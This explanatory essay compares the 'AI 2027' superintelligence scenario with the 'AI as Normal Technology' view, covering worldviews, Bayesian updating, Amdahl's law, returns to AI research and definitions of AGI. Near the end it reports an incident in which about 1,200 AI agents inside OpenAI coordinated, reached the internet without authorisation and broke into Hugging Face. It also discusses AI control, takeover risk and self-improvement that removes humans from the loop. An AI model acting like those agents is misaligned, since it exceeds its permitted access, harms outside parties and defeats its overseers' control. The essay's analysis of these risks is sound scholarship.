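# Why rival forecasts of AI's effects are hard to reconcile: assumptions, vocabulary, evidence and methods for settling the dispute

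## Two pictures of AI's future and what makes each a worldview

Forecasters disagree widely about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will improve, how fast people will adopt it, and how it will affect jobs, science and security. People who hold the superintelligence view expect AI to automate AI research soon, become far more capable than humans and transform the world within years. People who hold the normal technology view expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as electricity's did, because they think adoption and institutions determine how quickly those effects arrive.

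Both sides include people who work with current AI systems, and both follow the same news, so differences in knowledge do not explain the split. In late 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, the researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within a year, and many others stayed sceptical.

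### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The most discussed statement of the superintelligence view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains its AI systems to be good at AI research above all else. In early 2026 a system named Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster than it would otherwise be. By January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, triples the pace. This process is called recursive self-improvement, because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all people at all tasks, while China races to catch up and plots to steal the technology. The story has two endings,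 a "race" ending in which humanity dies out and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

*AI 2027* draws on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors considered the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thought the leap of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. The year in the title was their single most likely date for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said of the format that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if a particular one is unlikely.

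Twelve days after the scenario appeared, and by coincidence, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean "minor". They argue that economic and social transformation will take decades, since people must first turn new methods into products and then change how they work. Even in a world with far more advanced AI than today's, they expect people and organisations to stay in control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They recommend policies that build resilience, the capacity to cope with unforeseen harms, and warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turns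 out to be normal. They do not try to forecast further ahead, noting that someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

The two teams disagree less about the eventual size of the change than their titles suggest. Kokotajlo's team predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. Narayanan, in the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), also placed AI "on the scale of the industrial revolution". They disagree more sharply about how fast the change will happen and whether AI or people will direct it.

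Both groups restated their positions on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) held that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

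There are more than two camps. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguishes people who stress existential risk, accelerationists who want to unleash AI, and critical scholars who stress present harms. Some critics of AI reject the label "normal" itself, as Watters does in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). The dispute between Kokotajlo's team and Narayanan and Kapoor makes the best case study because the participants have documented it thoroughly. They have debated each other on record, and Kokotajlo's side disputed six theses from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one by one in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Members of both teams then signed a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

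### What a worldview contains

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to state a worldview rather than defend a single proposition, and they thought the rival worldview so dominant that its holders might not notice an alternative. They suggest that this dominance makes it hard to see why people might sincerely hold "dramatically differing opinions" about AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They list the parts of a worldview as "assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools, predictions, and (possibly) values". Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), applies the list to their debate with "AI 2027", in which each part has a counterpart.

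One clashing assumption concerns the limits of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution did not select humans for success in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think people are near the best possible score. According to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept this premise. They think human ability comes from mastering tools, including AI, so it rises as the tools improve.

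The two sides have trouble agreeing on vocabulary even when they cooperate. For the Asterisk statement, they defined "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor still had a reservation. They regard AGI of any kind as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they doubt that a company could create it in a laboratory.

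In the same statement, all the signatories expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years, but they interpret such results differently. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen treat some of those benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests measure real work poorly, so in their view a perfect score on a programming benchmark would not show that AI can start replacing programmers.

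Epistemic tools are the methods people trust for finding things out. Kokotajlo's team writes scenarios. When the team asked Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. When the team pressed them to describe 2035 or 2045, they declined, saying that scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview. They rely more on the history of earlier technologies and on measuring the present.

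The predictions differ most over the long term. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In 2025, the scenario's authors thought strong AGI was more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

Values matter when people use forecasts to set policy. An essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, rests partly on a principle of liberal democracy: the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government following that principle needs a publicly convincing case before it limits the open release of AI models. Someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcome could support the limit while agreeing on every probability. The word "possibly" in the list seems right, since two people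 with identical values could still disagree about everything else on it.

These parts support one another. Someone who assumes that institutions set the pace will read a benchmark record as news about laboratories, see little use in a dated story of laboratory breakthroughs, and keep predicting slow change. Someone who assumes that automated research can overcome most obstacles will read the same record as a sign of how near such research is, and will find a month-by-month scenario the natural way to think it through. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a compromise between the two views risks being an inconsistent "hodgepodge", and that if they are wrong they will probably be wrong wholesale. *On different worldviews*, by a commentator who leans to their side, similarly concludes that the dispute is less about concrete predictions than about whether to put AI at the centre of the picture. Yet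 the guide also concedes that a reader can consistently accept its economic arguments and doubt its safety arguments, so the parts cannot be as closely linked as "wholesale" implies.

### A description, a prediction and a prescription

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the sentence "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool that people can control. They predict that this will remain so for the foreseeable future and that AI will change society gradually. They prescribe that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and should keep control of it.

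This makes the claim harder to score than a plain forecast. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance by a fixed date will know by then whether it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and chose not to quantify probabilities. They did try to include predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, such as the one about forecasting elections. But they regard the core of their thesis as a causal account of how AI affects society, which they consider so weak a claim that many readers find it almost tautological. A weak claim rules out little, so few observations can count against it.

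The prescription adds a further difficulty, because no event can refute advice and because following the advice changes what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that human choices could produce radically different futures, including one like "AI 2027". If an AI system escaped human control in 2030, a critic would count this against the normal technology view, but a defender could answer that governments had ignored the view's recommendations. If change instead stayed slow because regulators followed the essay's advice, the prediction would have come true, but nobody could tell from this how fast AI would have spread without the regulators.

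Narayanan and Kapoor's view can still be refuted. In the Asterisk statement, they accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. "AI 2027" has a milder form of the same problem. It states that it is not a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy, but it also expresses a hope of helping to steer the world towards a better future. If people heed a warning, their response can make the forecast false.

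### Tools for comparing the two

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. One outcome rarely settles whether the forecast was good, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, but a long series of forecasts will show whether events a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

To score a forecast, people need a resolution, meaning a rule and a time for judging it right or wrong. Detailed scenarios are hard to score this way because they are unlikely to come true in full. If a story contains ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) therefore judge the "AI 2027" scenario by pace. They compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and put quantitative progress at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, which they provisionally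 raised to about 75% in July 2026. Their newest milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, will be harder to resolve. Lifland and colleagues define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI, and outsiders cannot observe that preference directly.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming that some other event happens. If the condition fails, nobody can score the forecast. Both sides now attach conditions to their main claims. Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Narayanan defends the normal technology framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. A government-imposed pause would void the first claim and a discontinuity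 would suspend the second, so both sides could avoid being proved wrong.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute, and a double crux is a question that is a crux for both sides. Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that it is not one for them, because they think a better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. However, they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

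Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a person from one hypothesis towards another. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

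A reader might start with odds of 1 to 4 for the superintelligence view against the normal technology view, or a 20% chance if these are the only two possibilities. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. Suppose we use 4% as the probability of this observation under the superintelligence view and 0.5%, a figure invented for this example, under the normal technology view. The likelihood ratio is then 4 divided by 0.5, or 8, which raises the reader's odds to 8 to 4, or a probability of about 67%. The observation favors the superintelligence view even though it was improbable under both, because the update depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

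Another reader also starts with a 20% probability for the superintelligence view, and agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that social effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, and that a new breakthrough is no reason to become more sceptical of their view. This reader gives the speed-up a 4% probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of the superintelligence view stays at 20%.

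## Assumptions about what limits the speed of change

A reader who learns that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and keeps the same odds between the two views, is assuming that laboratories can advance quickly while society changes at its usual pace. People who hold the superintelligence view reject that assumption. The two camps expect delays at different points in the chain of events that leads from a better AI system to a changed world.

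### From the laboratory outwards

In the superintelligence view, the decisive events happen inside AI companies. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this view to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design still better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". In the modern version, AI systems become capable enough to do AI research, companies hand the research over to them, the automated researchers build systems far more capable than people, and those systems transform the world.

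In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why AI research could accelerate itself. A company can almost immediately start using an improved AI system to develop the next one, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

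The last step, from superintelligence to a transformed world, depends on people using the new systems. Scott Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks three groups of users matter most: the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. He argues that AI companies face little regulation and know how to use AI, so little delays them. Once they have superintelligence, they can use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

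### From invention to new habits and laws

Narayanan and Kapoor take their sequence of stages from research on how earlier innovations spread. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates inventing new AI methods, developing products and using those products. The last two stages together make up diffusion. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give each stage an example, a way to measure it and its own limits on speed.

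| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps users | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and safety matters |
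| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

The limit on invention comes from researchers' own habits. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes at length, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. An increase in AI papers may therefore not bring a proportional increase in new ideas.

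The normal technology view's main example for innovation is the self-driving car. The program AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also had a feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this loop took over two decades, because safety limited how far they could expand each round of testing. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, later stages depend on earlier ones, and developers can improve the earlier ones only with feedback from the later ones. The normal technology view therefore includes a feedback loop too, but one that depends on using the technology in streets, hospitals and offices. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the same limit for AI agents that book travel.

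The evidence on adaptation is historical. An IMF article (2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power raised productivity only after 1830. Steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy, and getting the full benefit meant moving workers into factories. Cheaper or better technology does not always speed up adaptation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the delay is obviously harmful.

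### How much the slow part matters

Suppose a research project takes a year. AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project now takes (1 − s) + s/k years, so the whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share automated (s) | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
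|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | about 50 | 100 |

When 90% of research work is automated, replacing an AI that works 100 times faster than people with one that works a million times faster barely changes the overall speed of research. Automating another nine percentage points increases that speed more than fivefold. Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI works can therefore still disagree fivefold about the speed of research if they disagree about whether people will keep a tenth of the work or a hundredth.

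The formula is strict, since it assumes that nobody can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Researchers sometimes can. A team with poor judgement about which experiment to run might run all of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research with some substitution of this kind. If AI labour is unlimited, research capacity in the model rises to

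(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times its human-only level, where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With σ = 0, automating 90% of tasks gives a ceiling of 10, as in the table. With σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 370. Progress would speed up by less than that, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and new ideas get harder to find. Still, the ceiling depends enormously on a number that few people in the public debate ever mention.

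The same arithmetic applies to the whole path from invention to social transformation. If a technology would normally take 30 years to go from first research to full use, including six years in the laboratory, making the laboratory work 100 times faster would still leave a path of just over 24 years. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they write that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Alexander's argument requires AI to shorten the other 24 years as well. If AI also made that part of the path ten times faster, the whole path would take about two and a half years.

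### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Automating a fixed share of research gives a one-off gain. For recursive self-improvement to sustain itself, each gain has to lead to enough further research to produce the next, even as discoveries get harder to make. Economists summarise the balance between these two effects as the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing, so a company that doubles it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

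In the simplest case, AI does all the research and no effort is duplicated. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long and progress stays steady. If r is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer than the last and progress slows, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* labels a "fizzle". If r is 1.2, each takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than eight years. In practice, progress would accelerate until something else stopped it. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires r > 1, meaning that each doubling of research input must yield more than one doubling of software efficiency.

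Current estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that, at those values and with no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate that fully automating AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They put the chance that progress would accelerate after that initial boost at about 60%.

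Tadepalli splits the condition for an explosion in two, requiring returns above 1 both for efficiency and for capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo any star researcher, which Tadepalli finds implausible. A million copies of an AI that cannot do a task will not get it done, and an AI that can do almost everything adds little if the company can afford to run only a few copies. Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

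That figure is close to 50%, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast efficiency will improve. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so a forecaster's choice of estimate largely determines the forecast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise attributes the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models.

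Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even with high returns. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest objections. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labour can replace computing power, and their two versions of the model gave different answers. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

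Training data could run short too. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI will have to produce its own high-quality data once it surpasses human experts, but predicts that this will slow an explosion without preventing it. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, forecasts that many kinds of friction will make progress look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

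So the evidence is strong enough to take self-sustaining acceleration seriously, but too weak to justify much confidence that it will or won't happen. It also concerns only the first three steps of the superintelligence chain, so even if r were well above 1, we could not infer from it how long a hospital would take to change its procedures.

### Alexander's six objections

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander's six objections point by point because they felt his reply "mostly talks past us". In their guide, they discussed self-improvement, the speed of adoption and human ability at some length, and touched on the other topics only when restating their own position.

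The first objection is to the claim that AI spreads slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety. Alexander answers that they studied the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of change. A hospital holds long meetings before it buys software that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such totals mix trivial uses with serious ones. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 11% of doctors in 2023 and 12% in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

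Those figures are old, and AI use has grown a great deal since, but the underlying argument still matters. Alexander is right that a technology people can use without permission avoids some of the delays that held back earlier ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a hospital has not yet been reorganised just because a doctor there uses a chatbot, and the gains from steam and electricity came from reorganisation.

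Alexander also disputes that AI progress has strict speed limits. He argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how much data current AI needs, and future systems may need less. A commenter who has taught motorcycling objected that learners master the odd movements of steering through a bend without anyone explaining them. They may be relying on abilities that evolved long before motorcycles, in which case a teenager's few months of practice are a poor measure of how little data driving requires.

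A further problem with the example is that learning a skill and proving to others that it is safe are separate tasks. Even if an AI needs very little data to design a drug, doctors who want to know the drug's effects after five years have to wait five years, unless they come to trust a simulation. Better learning would therefore remove only some of the limits in the normal technology chain.

Alexander answers the claim that superintelligence is incoherent by comparing intelligence to size. Size also has many dimensions, yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, the ability to change one's surroundings.

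Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and similar safeguards to keep AI under human control even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. They wrote in the guide that achieving such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Alexander agrees that control helps in the early stages and might work indefinitely on weak systems, but he thinks using it against a superintelligence would be like using a good password against a foreign intelligence service. His objection therefore depends on the forecast of how capable AI will become.

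The fifth thesis is about what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risks, whose true probability might be zero and where research could settle the matter. They put catastrophic misalignment in this group and nuclear war outside it. Alexander finds this distinction incoherent, since forecasters cannot agree on nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He adds that in early 2020 many people dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. The guide contains no answer to this. Alexander is right that calling a risk speculative does not make it small. The label may still help a government decide where research would be most useful, and Narayanan and Kapoor want reducing uncertainty to be a major goal of policy.

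Finally, Alexander objects to putting off preparation for distant risks. He guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor place transformative AI 50 to 100 years away, because they compare it with early industrialisation. He argues that people should start preparing now even if it is that far off, just as earlier generations should have used antibiotics more sparingly. Narayanan and Kapoor have not adopted his guess, and they rely on resilience for whatever comes later. In practice the two teams are closer than this disagreement suggests, because both favour transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

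### A crux for one side

Alexander calls self-improvement the "key point of disagreement" and complains that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a side issue. The two causal chains explain why it is decisive only for him. His forecast depends on AI research becoming self-sustaining, but even if that happens, the outside obstacles in Narayanan and Kapoor's chain remain. To change their minds, he would have to show that more capable AI can remove those obstacles too, and his essay has little on this beyond the remark about bureaucracies.

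Some obstacles limit the building of powerful AI, and others limit its use. The historical evidence is weakest for building. AI research is mostly digital work with clear measures of success, and AI companies adopt their own tools at once, so slow customers and old laws barely affect them. They are still limited by computing power, training runs that can last three months or more, and any work that people cannot hand over to AI.

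Narayanan makes the case for that last obstacle in an online note from September 2026. He argues that people can hand AI any job they understand well enough to specify as a task, but that the work between tasks is hard to formalise and will stay with humans. He cites software companies where AI writes nearly all the code but which still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

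In terms of the formula, Narayanan predicts that s will stay well short of 1. Tadepalli's high estimate of capability returns implies that the human share shrinks quickly, but it comes from METR's tests, which largely leave out the kind of work Narayanan has in mind. Those tests use tasks with measured human completion times, and somebody had to specify each task before anyone could time it. The speed-up at Anthropic, most of which METR attributes to AI help with code according to Salvaggio, does not settle whether his prediction is right either.

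The case that outside obstacles slow change is much stronger for the use of AI than for its development. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Yet even they accept that superhuman AI may not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik similarly distinguishes faster progress in AI models from faster change in society, and suspects that greater capability will remove fewer of the barriers than people assume.

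History, however, is a less certain guide here than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. People had to do all the work of redesigning factories and retraining workers for electricity, whereas AI can do some of the work of adapting to it. Delays from planning, training and paperwork may therefore shrink, but delays from construction, clinical observation or political disagreement probably will not.

Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits are good evidence that economic change will be gradual, but much weaker evidence that danger will grow gradually. They argue that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, but a dangerous deployment can be very small. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI, assigned to separate cybersecurity tests, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into the AI company Hugging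 Face. This happened without any customer having to adopt anything. Military use could also bypass the ordinary market, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave it out of their analysis, although the military is one of Alexander's three key users.

Narayanan has since moved some way towards this distinction, and now comes close to treating self-improvement as a crux about safety, though still as a side issue for jobs. In September 2025 the guide applied the normal technology framework to "hypothetical developments such as self-improvement". In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan made an exception for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, but he kept the economic half of the argument, that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He concedes more in the September note, where he writes that "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop,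 is where the balance between human and AI control can break, and proposes it as a target for regulation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly warns of losing control.

The word "discontinuity" could still cause disagreement, because Alexander does not predict one. The curves in his team's model are smooth but extremely steep, and he compares them to the face of Mount Everest. If "AI 2027" came true, no single month would have to break from the one before, and a defender of the normal technology view could keep waiting for the exception to apply. Narayanan's keynote offers a better test, which is whether AI's effects start to look very different from those of the past. But people can apply that test only after the effects have arrived, whereas a company that had removed humans from its research loop would know it immediately.

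## Words that carry assumptions

The two camps also disagree over words other than "discontinuity", and some of these cause more trouble because accepting the word means accepting an answer. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Donald Trump proposed renaming today's most advanced AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it wins. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language misdirects public concern and the law. Anyone who adopts Trump's name accepts that superintelligence already exists, and anyone who calls AI "normal technology" accepts almost as large an assumption in the opposite direction.

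### What kind of thing AGI is

People use "AGI" for very different levels of ability. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose mean AI that can do almost any single cognitive task as well as a person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI mean AI that can do Nobel Prize-level work. Elon Musk means AI that is smarter than the smartest human. Others think AGI has already arrived. *AGI is Here* describes current models as "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the label.

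Forecasters could solve that problem by agreeing on a level. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection in *AGI is not a milestone* is harder to meet, because it concerns what the word describes. They argue that OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", describes a property of the world, not of an AI system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. If they refuse, the system cannot do the job, however capable it is.

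Other definitions rely on tests, such as exam questions in mathematics and physics. A company can run these tests in its own laboratory, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such definitions encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful. Definitions that refer to a system's inner workings, such as whether it understands cause and effect, are hard to apply because nobody can reliably observe those workings.

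The forecast date for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Suppose a system passes every test in 2028 but businesses take until 2050 to reorganise around it. AGI then arrives in 2028 by the test definition and around 2050 by OpenAI's. Two forecasters who predicted these events correctly but used different definitions would seem to disagree by about 22 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in treating AGI as a property of the world rather than of the system. We say a surgeon can operate even when she is on holiday, because "can" normally refers to what someone would do in suitable conditions. People could define AGI in the same way, as a system that would outperform experts if it had the access and permissions that experts have. *Position* (2023), a proposal to grade AGI by levels, similarly separates what a system can do from its autonomy and risks, which it treats as matters of deployment.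 Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about evidence. They doubt that anyone can realistically simulate a messy workplace. If they are right, nobody can know in advance how a system would perform in one, and AGI would be hard to detect, but it could still be a property of the system.

### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether a dispute is only about words in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The people in the dispute stop using the contested word and look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, they were arguing about more than words, and if they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

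Chalmers takes an example from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once they describe the two paths without saying "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

Some disputes about AGI seem to be about the word itself. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he had seen AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. If both sides agree on which tasks o3 completes and how often it fails, they disagree only about the label. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people also had different fields in mind, and the gap between a capable model and a useful product varies greatly from one field to another.

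The dispute between the two camps does not dissolve so easily.

| Question without the word "AGI" | Kokotajlo's team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon match experts on most existing benchmarks? | Yes | Yes |
| Could a company tell in its own laboratory that its system can replace experts? | Yes, at least for its own AI researchers | No, only wide use would show it |
| Would such a system transform the economy within a few years? | Yes | No, adoption would take decades |
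| Could people control it by limiting what they let it do? | Only in the early stages | Yes |

Most of the disagreement therefore remains when the word is removed. But the test can miss an ambiguity if the replacement word shares it. Narayanan and Kapoor may read "can replace experts" as "could do so under the laws and habits we have", while Kokotajlo's team may read it as "would do so if people let it". Chalmers suggests treating two such senses as separate words. The forecasters could then give a date for each.

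Microsoft and OpenAI have applied a version of the test to a contract. From 2019, their agreement let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a newsletter essay, the companies removed that clause in April 2026 and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032, whose arrival will be much easier to agree on than the achievement of AGI.

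### Tasks and occupations

Wording also affects forecasts by people outside the dispute. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. In the 2022 survey, the gap was about a century.

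An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of wording. But the two questions also differed in other ways. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and only those who answered about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

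The researchers may also have had a sensible reason for their answers. Narayanan later argued that the work between tasks will stay with humans. That view would lead to these answers, because people include the work of joining tasks together when they picture a job but leave it out when they picture a list of tasks. The researchers gave both dates before the advances of the past three years, so the dates are now outdated. But a forecaster who combines surveys on "human-level AI" without checking the questions could still introduce an error of decades.

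### Superintelligence and power

*AI as IA* (2025) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom also considered narrower kinds that surpass people in only one domain, and by that standard chess programs have been superintelligent for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for AI that far exceeds human abilities on any conceivable task.

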